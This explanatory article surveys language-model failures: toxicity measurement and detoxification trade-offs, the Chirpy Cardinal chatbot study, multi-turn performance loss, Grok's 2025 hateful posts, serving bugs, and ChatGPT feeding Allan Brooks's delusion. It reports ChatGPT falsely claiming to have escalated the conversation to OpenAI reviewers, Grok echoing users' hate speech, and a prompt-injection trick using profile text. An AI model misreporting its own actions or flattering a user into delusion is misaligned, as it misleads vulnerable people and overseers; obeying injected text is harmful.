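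A developer can also let the model write several replies and use a classifier to show the user only the least toxic one. If the classifier makes no mistakes, this fails only when all n replies are toxic, which has probability p^n, where p is the chance that a single reply is toxic. With ten replies, that practically never happens at p = 2%, but it happens 35% of the time at p = 90%. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that this method did poorly on toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely wrote a clean continuation to choose.

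### What the remedies cost

The remedies hardly affected fluency in Gehman and colleagues' own test. GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 18.0 to between 18.6 and 19.0 after further training, labels or the vocabulary shift.

Xu and colleagues studied which groups detoxification disadvantaged. They compared non-toxic tweets in what they call White-Aligned English with equivalents in African-American English, and also tested tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Another method, GeDi, steers the model with a second, smaller one. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English without GeDi, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest setting.

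Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with ones from plain GPT-2, and more than 80% found GeDi's less relevant to the prompt. All the methods produced worse text after prompts in African-American English, and the text tended to change the subject. Part of the overall loss of quality came from training the methods on news-site comments and testing them on tweets, but that does not readily explain why quality fell more for one dialect.

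The more likely explanation is the labelled data from which the methods learned what to avoid. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for rudeness, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. A model steered by such a classifier avoids both. Xu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Zo, the successor to Tay, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

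Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found the same trade-off in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Simple remedies did well on the automatic scores but left models worse at handling texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, so some of the toxicity that seemed impossible to remove was apparently a scoring error.

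### Problems with the scorer

Gehman and colleagues knew that Perspective was imperfect. When three of them judged 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, they agreed with it 80% of the time. They still held that its score could be read as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real stream of text. In such a collection, a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability that a text is toxic. If only 4% of texts are toxic, and toxic and clean texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's collection, the same score means a probability of about 27%.

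The errors are also uneven across groups and languages. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In another test, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective scores each text without its context, so it may flag a reply that condemns hate speech, while hatred in polite language gets through. These flaws compound when developers use Perspective both to clean the training data and to grade the model, because a model that has learned Perspective's errors gets a good grade.

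Perspective's scoring also changed over time. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of toxic prompts had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. Jigsaw had retrained the software, often without announcing it. The team also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place for low toxicity. A difference between a new model's score and one published in 2020 may therefore reflect the change in Perspective.

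Researchers will soon be unable to repeat these measurements because Jigsaw is closing the Perspective API, which produced the toxicity scores. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts as a record, and recommend human labels for new work where possible. But the 2020 experiment produced about 2.5 million continuations per model, far more than people could have read, and Pozzobon and colleagues warn that reading highly toxic text can cause raters lasting psychological harm.

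### Raw models and assistants in 2026

Raw models still produce toxic text from harmless prompts. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with GPT-2, sampling one continuation per prompt. They report that 4.2% of continuations from non-toxic prompts were toxic. The 2020 result implies a rate of 2.6% if every prompt is equally risky. A higher rate is expected if some prompts account for most of the risk, but the changes in Perspective make the comparison rough.

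They also tested DExperts, a method from 2021 that combines the original model with an "expert" trained on clean comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones:

P(token) ∝ P_base × (P_expert / P_anti)^α

Suppose an insult and a neutral word each have a probability of 10% in the original model. The expert assigns 2% to the insult and 12% to the neutral word, while the anti-expert assigns 20% to the insult and 8% to the neutral word. At α = 1.5, the setting in the study, the neutral word becomes about 58 times as likely as the insult.

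With DExperts, none of the continuations were toxic, but each took about 2 seconds instead of 0.2. Surana and colleagues do not give the number of prompts, and even zero toxic outputs in 1,000 samples would be compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements that avoid slurs, 1.5% of the outputs were toxic. They interpret this as a weakness against subtle hatred, which is plausible, but they did not run plain GPT-2 on the same prompts for comparison. The true rate may also be higher, because Perspective is bad at recognising this kind of text.

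Most people now use assistants, which developers make by further training a raw model to follow instructions and give acceptable replies. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested two models in both raw and assistant form.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 2.6% | 62.8% |
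| Mistral 7B, raw | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 4.7% | 79.3% |

These percentages are not comparable with those from 2020. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but for toxic prompts several of them exceed the average of the highest scores, so that description cannot be right. They are more likely shares of prompts or outputs. The two forms of each model can still be compared with each other, because the prompts and the scorer were the same.

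Both assistants are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of the rates for today's large commercial systems. Those systems can fail too, as Grok's hateful posts in 2025 showed. In this test, assistant training cut toxicity by a factor of about five to eight after harmless prompts, but only by a fifth to a third after toxic ones.

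## A chatbot with real users: the Chirpy Cardinal study

In the toxicity experiments, researchers chose every prompt and no users took part. *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) studied a language model while it talked to members of the public. The model was part of Chirpy Cardinal, which Stanford entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for social chatbots.

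From December 2019 to June 2020, American users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa could say "let's chat" and be connected to a randomly chosen competing bot. They talked for as long as they liked and then gave a rating from 1 to 5. Chirpy averaged 3.6, and its median conversation lasted 2 minutes and 16 seconds. Chirpy won second place, according to Stanford's blog post about the project.

### How the bot worked

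Chirpy combined scripts, retrieved text and a language model, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on empathetic conversations. The model handled personal topics such as food, family and feelings. A script asked the first question, such as what the user had eaten for dinner. After each answer, the model wrote 20 possible replies using nucleus sampling. To avoid repetition, a program removed any that reused a three-word sequence from earlier in the discussion. It then normally chose the longest remaining reply that contained a question. These discussions averaged only 2.75 bot messages, because the model tended to derail longer ones.

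Similar models had done well with paid testers. But See (2021) points out in *Neural Generation of Open-Ended Text and Dialogue* that such tests usually take place under carefully controlled conditions. The testers typically type, and the researchers may limit the topic or length. Alexa users spoke at home, often over background noise, and the speech recognition software made mistakes. In one example, the model received "maybe go to cost coat" as the user's plan for the day. Users also disagreed about what a bot may ask. Some confided in Chirpy, while others answered "What are you up to today?" with "are you spying on me".

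### What went wrong

See and Manning collected 393,841 exchanges and randomly sampled 100 of them. A team member labelled the errors in each model reply without seeing how the user responded. A reply could contain several errors.

| Error | Example | All 100 replies | 69 replies to clear, contented users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the user | The user asks for music, and the bot says "I love music" | 20% | 14.5% |
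| Inventing facts | The user only gets as far as "well i", and the bot asks "what kind of sandwich?" | 17% | 10.1% |
| Faulty logic | The user will visit a grandmother, and the bot is "sorry to hear that" | 15% | 17.4% |
| Redundant question | The user played with a sister, and the bot asks "Do you have a sister?" | 12% | 15.9% |
| Unclear reply | "I like to read, watch movies, do any sports?" | 12% | 7.2% |
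| Repetition | The bot rephrases a question it has already asked | 6% | 4.3% |
| Insult | The user is sad, and the bot says "I suppose you have no friends?" | 1% | 1.4% |
| Any of these | | 53% | 46.4% |

The last column leaves out cases where the user's words were unclear or the user had already shown dissatisfaction. Unclear speech accounted for 22 of the 100 cases and roughly quadrupled the odds of an invented fact and of an unclear reply. But 32 of the 53 faulty replies went to users who had spoken clearly and had not yet shown dissatisfaction, so clearer speech input would not have prevented most of them.

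These percentages are approximate. With 100 replies, the margin of error on the 53% is about ten points either way, and the figure for insults is based on a single reply. A second annotator often disagreed with the first about what counted as faulty logic.

### A failed exchange

See and Manning illustrate the problem with a conversation about a cat. Chirpy asks "How are you doing today?", and the user answers "ok but my cat threw up on the couch". The message is clear and easy to respond to, but the model writes "oh no! did you get a new cat?", and the user replies "what". The sympathy is appropriate, but the question makes little sense because nothing suggests that the old cat is gone.

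Hand-written rules then search the user's words for signs of dissatisfaction. If they flag the "what", Chirpy can apologise or change the subject. Otherwise, the model has to continue a conversation that now includes its own strange question.

In the same example, the model could have replied "oh no! did you clean it up?", and the user would have said "yeah". Because Chirpy preferred the longest question, it would have selected the reply about the new cat instead.

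### Complaints as a warning signal

The team identified eight kinds of user dissatisfaction, including asking what the bot meant, accusing it of not listening, objecting to a personal question and ending the conversation. An automatic classifier found at least one of them in 11.6% of user responses. The most common were requests to stop (3.7%), requests for clarification (2.3%) and offensive remarks (1.5%). Requests to stop are an ambiguous sign of dissatisfaction, because every conversation has to end.

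Only 8 of the 53 faulty replies in the random sample led to immediate dissatisfaction. Some users helped the bot, for example by explaining what cleaning a room involves. An operator who reviewed only conversations with complaints would have missed most of the errors. Complaints were also an imprecise guide to what had gone wrong. In 28% of the complaints about repetition, the annotator found no error in the reply, perhaps because the user was thinking of an earlier part of the conversation or another bot.

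Dissatisfaction also escalated if Chirpy failed to address it. Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to become offensive, even after a good reply. Stanford describes a separate experiment in which politely declining to engage with an offensive remark and changing the subject cut repeat offences by up to 53%.

### Predicting dissatisfaction

See and Manning then tried to prevent complaints. They labelled 3,240 user remarks by hand and used a program to label the rest according to the most similar remarks in that set. They then used these labels to train a second model to estimate, from a conversation and a proposed reply, how likely the user's next remark was to express dissatisfaction.

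The predictor's estimates had a correlation of 0.30 with the automatic labels and 0.28 with human ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. It relied heavily on whether the user was already dissatisfied. Across different conversations, its estimates had practically no correlation (0.02) with whether the bot's reply contained an error.

The predictor could still be useful for choosing between replies to the same message, since the user's mood is the same for all of them. The team took 270 conversations in which the user was clear and not yet dissatisfied, and generated 20 replies for each. An evaluator judged the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction against a random one from the other 19, without knowing which was which. The evaluator preferred the predictor's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random reply in 35.6%, and had no preference in the rest.

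The improvement is modest, and the evidence for it is not strong. See and Manning report a p-value of 0.03, but that figure matches a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.06. They also compared the predictor with random choice, whereas the live bot normally chose the longest question. The team had not yet built the predictor into Chirpy when Stanford published its blog post.

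### Tasks spread over several messages

See and Manning expected a much larger model to make very different errors, so the 53% is weak evidence about today's assistants. There is no recent equivalent. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) bases its categories of failure on real conversations with a deployed system, but a filter had already marked the sampled conversations as likely problems, so they can't be used to estimate a general error rate.

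*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about one of Chirpy's weaknesses, its poor use of what the user had said earlier. The study took about 600 tasks that models could do from a single message and divided each into pieces. One task is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Another language model, playing the user, first asks only when Jay will be ready, then reveals at most one more fact per message.

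The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain of twelve. But the melting is mentioned last, and a model that has not yet processed it may divide 60 by 20 and answer three hours. It then has to discard that answer.

The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times per task and condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores fell by an average of 39% compared with the original single message. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. These are the scores out of 100 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test:

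| Task | Original message | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |

To separate lost ability from lost reliability, the team looked at the spread of scores when a model attempted the same task ten times. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of those scores, a measure of how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs:

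U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell from 83 to 71 on good runs and from 70 to 20 on bad ones, so it could often still do the task, but users could no longer rely on it.

Laban and colleagues attribute this to the models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then relying on their own earlier answers. When a final message repeated all the facts, GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the reminder. But it scored 90.9 when it received the same facts at the start, so the earlier conversation apparently still lowered its score by about 14 points.

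Lowering the temperature to 0 hardly helped, since a single different token early on can change everything that follows. In the ICLR 2026 version, Laban and colleagues report that warning the model to expect incomplete instructions improved scores by only about 1%.

The simulation is easier than real life in some ways, because the user eventually provides every fact and the model gets credit for its best attempt. It is also harder, since few people reveal their needs one fact at a time, but in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two messages still caused a large drop in performance. All six tasks have checkable answers, so the experiment does not show how models perform in small talk or creative writing. Performance hardly changed when the team tested translation, where a model can handle each new sentence separately.

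### Results for newer models

ICLR gave the study one of its two Outstanding Paper awards. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge concerns about its dated models but consider its conclusions still relevant. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new drop as relative to results with all the pieces in one message, and the original drop would have been about 36% by that measure.

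*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares old and new models more fairly by running both on the same six kinds of task. Splitting the task lowered scores by 19.3 points for GPT-4o, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the test, thus lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, but the problem is far from solved.

Other results from 2026 vary with the task. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading a task over several messages lowered the average accuracy of eight models by 36.3 points. Accuracy fell by a further 5.6 points when the simulated user also proposed a change and went through with it, and by a further 8.1 when the user proposed a change and then dropped it. But GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on code in every multi-message condition. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026)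 reports that looking up documents does not remove the problem.

Voice systems are the closest modern match to Chirpy. *SCB* (2026) tested four commercial ones, and all did worse when they received information in pieces than when they received all the pieces at once. The loss ranged from 5 points for GPT-4o Realtime to about 25 for two of the others. These systems are no longer new and the test measures reasoning, so the results don't show how often a current voice assistant would ask about a new cat.

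*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) comes closer to real users because it takes its questions from patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, though follow-up questions may simply be harder.

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model for a summary of their requests and start a new conversation with it. Li and colleagues tested the effect of discarding a model's earlier replies by replacing them all with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failures but made 15% of the successes wrong. Some of those changes probably came from simply running the model again. Still, discarding the old replies seems worthwhile when the user knows that the answer is wrong, though not when the user is merely unsure about an answer that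 is probably right.

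## Off-topic and hateful posts by Grok in 2025

Chirpy talked to one household at a time, but Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers publicly on X (formerly Twitter). Anyone can tag it under a post, and its reply appears in the thread. By spring 2025, users were asking it to settle their arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

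In May and July 2025, Grok posted replies that xAI later disowned. The company traced both failures to the system prompt, the instructions an operator puts before every conversation, which users usually do not see.

### May 2025: South Africa in answers about baseball

On 14 May, X users asked Grok about a wrestling match, a baseball player's earnings and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and its replies brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC got similar replies when it tried. CNBC also asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, and Grok denied it. The denial is weak evidence, because a model generates statements about its own instructions in the same way as any other text.

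xAI announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. It described the new instruction only as one that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The replies went on for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI then reversed the change and admitted that its author had got around the company's review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports.

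Something similar had happened in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for that change too. After the May incident, it began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter checks on employees who edit the prompt and a 24-hour team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

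Around the same time, Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same modification was responsible.

### July 2025: sixteen hours of hateful replies

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI now instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to Fortune (2025), such claims had to be substantiated, and xAI also added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

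On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It made some of the Nazi references unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI apologised late that Friday, but it did not blame the weekend's changes. It blamed a software update that had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and had slipped a set of outdated instructions into the prompt. To find the harmful ones, its engineers ran ablations, which means that they removed parts of the prompt and compared the results. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduces the three passages they identified. One told Grok "You tell it like it is" and that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last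 began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and asked Grok not to repeat what the post already said.

xAI said these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its other values. The company said they also led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. xAI says it noticed the replies that morning. If it meant morning in Pacific time, the bot kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew. The fault began overnight, when the team xAI had promised in May should have been on duty, although the worst replies may not have appeared until later.

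xAI paused Grok's public replies that evening, while private chats continued, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. It removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt. It had also deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, but a version of that line was back in the revised prompts quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. It now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

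Outsiders could not check xAI's explanation against the published prompts. Willison searched the prompts' history and did not find the line about offending people, and he noted that xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Publishing the prompts, the main remedy from May, therefore gave the public no chance to spot the instructions that xAI blamed in July.

In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggests a different cause, that xAI had quietly started using its next model, Grok 4. Ringer also suggests that xAI would probably have to retrain it. xAI's ablations are evidence that the prompt was a cause, but they do not rule out a contribution from the model, which had to be capable of writing such posts.

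### How one line can change every reply

The system prompt is part of the text from which a model computes every token. If s is the system prompt and c is the thread with the user's question, the probability of a reply is a product over its tokens:

P(reply | s, c) = Π_t P(token_t | s, c, earlier tokens of the reply)

The prompt s appears in every factor, whatever the question is about. A programmer can write an ordinary rule that runs only when somebody asks about South Africa, but the network has to infer from the wording of a prompt when an instruction applies. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts".

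Even a weak influence can matter over many replies. Suppose a new line raises the raw score of one word by 5 at temperature 1. This multiplies the word's odds by e^5, or about 148, so a word that had a 0.01% chance of opening a reply now has a chance of about 1.5%. It would open about 146 of every 10,000 replies instead of one.

The July instructions worked less directly, since they mentioned neither Jews nor Hitler. An instruction to match the tone of a post produces a friendly reply in a thread about recipes and a vile one in a thread among extremists. This is the Yea-sayer effect, which the operator's prompt made worse. A tester who tried the same instructions on polite questions might have noticed only that Grok had become livelier.

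The New York Times put the same 41 questions to Grok under successive prompts to measure how prompt changes affected its political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok's answer on political violence had already shifted against the left by 6 July, before the update that xAI blamed. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) shows that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. xAI could shift Grok's answers by changing a few words in the prompt, but it could not reliably control the direction of the shift.

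### Posting straight to a public feed

Grok posted its replies on X as soon as it wrote them, without human approval, so no one could have stopped the first hateful one before it appeared. People could report a post and xAI could delete it, but only after others had read it. To prevent more hateful replies, xAI had to switch off the public bot.

Public posting also let one bad reply lead to others, because Grok read the earlier posts in a thread before it answered, and these could include its own. The effect also outlasted the thread. A few days later, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" joke and gave that as the answer, according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes. xAI changed the prompt again.

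During the July incident, xAI said that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". An automatic filter of this kind can check posts faster than human reviewers can, and praise of Hitler is easy for it to detect. The May replies would have been harder to catch, because a calm paragraph about South African farmers may get a low toxicity score. Its main fault is that it does not answer the user's question about baseball.

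### Nonsense from faulty software

A chatbot can also fail when its network and instructions haven't changed. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to ramble. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes a reply that included the words "mind-ocean jello type". *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (Griffin, 2024) describes replies in "Spanglish" that users hadn't requested.

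OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to an update intended to improve the user experience. Software represents tokens as numbers, and the update introduced a bug in the step that selects them. On certain configurations of graphics processors, the system picked slightly wrong numbers. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated tokens, so a small error can produce a completely wrong word. OpenAI identified the bug within minutes of opening its investigation and declared it resolved the next morning. A test on other hardware would not have revealed the bug, which may be why it reached users.

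Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took weeks to diagnose a more complicated failure in 2025. Its report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes overlapping bugs. The first began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this worse on 29 August, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

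On 25 August, a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug made the decoder drop the most likely token. In December 2024, engineers had found that this occasionally happened because some steps used 16-bit arithmetic and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a fault in the approximate method that the software used to find the top tokens quickly. The method should have risked errors only among the least likely of these tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes.

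A decoder that loses the top token can still produce a sensible sentence. If it loses "mat" after "The cat fell asleep on the", it can choose "sofa" and no reader will notice, but losing "America" after "the United States of" ruins the sentence. Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

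The first bug was also hard to find because once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. At the initial 0.8% rate, a tester who sent 100 independent requests would have had about a 55% chance of hitting the fault at least once, but one who sent 100 messages in a single conversation would have had a chance of little more than 0.8%.

Users complained, but their reports described different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company later thanked users for detailed reports. It switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, added a test for unexpected characters and began running quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

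### Similar incidents in 2026

Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Later that month, it tried to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. The model lost the reasons for its earlier choices and began to repeat itself. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. This lowered the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed the line four days later.

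Grok had two further failures in August. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that users got it to post abusive falsehoods about Musk and a call for violence by asking it to repeat text from their profiles. A similar trick had worked on Tay ten years earlier. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that a Grok response described the episode as a "prompt-injection glitch". Prompt injection means planting text that a model will treat as an instruction.

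About a week later, some users of a version called Grok Lite received strings of unrelated words. One had asked for a PDF and got a reply that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) reports that the company called this a rare, temporary glitch and pointed to a status page that showed no incidents. The company suggested starting a new chat, but some users still got gibberish after reloading the page. The output resembles ChatGPT's in 2024, but outsiders can't tell whether the cause was similar because the company hasn't given a technical explanation.

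### Operators' mistakes or an unpredictable model

Defenders of language models can fairly object that people caused most of these failures. Someone edited a prompt, reused old code or misconfigured a server, and the failures stopped when engineers undid the change. On this view, the incidents show the need for better engineering but provide little evidence about whether models are unpredictable.

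The objection holds for the software bugs of 2024 and 2025, because they damaged the path between the network and the user, and any complex online service can have such faults. It also applies to most of the May incident, since an employee who can secretly rewrite a bot's instructions could do harm with a much simpler program. However, whoever wrote the instruction presumably did not want it to appear in answers about baseball salaries.

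The July incident fits the objection less well. xAI's engineers could read every line of the prompt, yet they needed experiments to find out which lines had caused the problem. Anthropic's length limit is even stronger evidence against the objection, because nobody bypassed a procedure. The company tested the line for several weeks and saw no decline. One test showed a 3% drop only after the company removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In both cases the operator made the mistake, but the model's response to ordinary English made it hard to foresee. In the case of Grok 4's surname, no one had given a bad instruction. The model searched the web on its own and took its answer from the results.

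### Reviewing changes and reading outputs

Reviewing a change before release and reading the resulting output catch different faults. The companies' accounts suggest the following comparison.

| Fault | Review or testing before release | Reading the output |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on South Africa | Would catch it, if nobody could bypass the review | Obvious from one reply |
| Grok's hateful posts | Would need the complete prompt and tests on hostile threads | Obvious from one reply |
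| ChatGPT's nonsense | Would need a test on the affected hardware | Obvious from one reply |
| Thai or Chinese characters from Claude | Would need a test on the affected servers | Obvious, but only in affected replies |
| Claude's lost top token | Likely to miss it | Often invisible |
| Claude Code's length limit | Would need broad tests of each line | Practically invisible in a single reply |

A reviewer would have needed to see the final text that Grok received, including anything old code added, and not just the file on GitHub. The reviewer would also have needed to test that text on the kinds of threads Grok joins, because the three July lines look like harmless advice on style.

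Code review can also miss bugs. Several human and automated reviews missed Anthropic's bug that deleted old reasoning, as did automated tests and staff who used the product. The company later had its models review the same code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant files, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Reviews by newer models may catch more of these bugs before release.

A person who read Grok's replies before they went out would have stopped both the South African digressions and the praise of Hitler, without knowing anything about the prompt. Such a reader would have missed a small decline in quality, however, because no single reply would look suspicious. If a change reduced a model's success rate from 80% to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual standard of statistical significance.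 This kind of fault calls for large automated tests, and Anthropic now runs a broad set of them for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

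## A long ChatGPT conversation that fed a delusion

The harm to Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, built up over about three weeks of private conversation with ChatGPT, whereas anyone who read one of Grok's hateful posts could see that something had gone wrong. Brooks's case was a slow version of the Yea-sayer effect, in which a system agrees with something harmful the user has said.

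### Three weeks in May 2025

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that ChatGPT then told him the formula would break the internet and advised him to warn national security agencies. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated signals from his "future self" as evidence that he could not die. Brooks came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him.

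The conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He told The New York Times that the experience had left him shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, analysed the full transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for validating him too much. Adler told Nolan that the classifiers' signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI could therefore have noticed the problem as it happened, but it had not arranged for anyone or anything to respond.

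One transcript isn't enough to judge how useful such an alarm would be across all of ChatGPT, because it doesn't reveal the rate of false alarms. A classifier for excessive praise may also flag a chatbot that overpraises someone's holiday poem. Repeated flags over hundreds of hours would be a more selective signal than a single flag.

### A report that never reached OpenAI

Once Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he questioned this, it said that his distressed language had automatically triggered a flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

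ChatGPT had made all of this up. It could not send a conversation to human reviewers or see whether an automatic system had flagged one. Adler knew OpenAI's systems well, but he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

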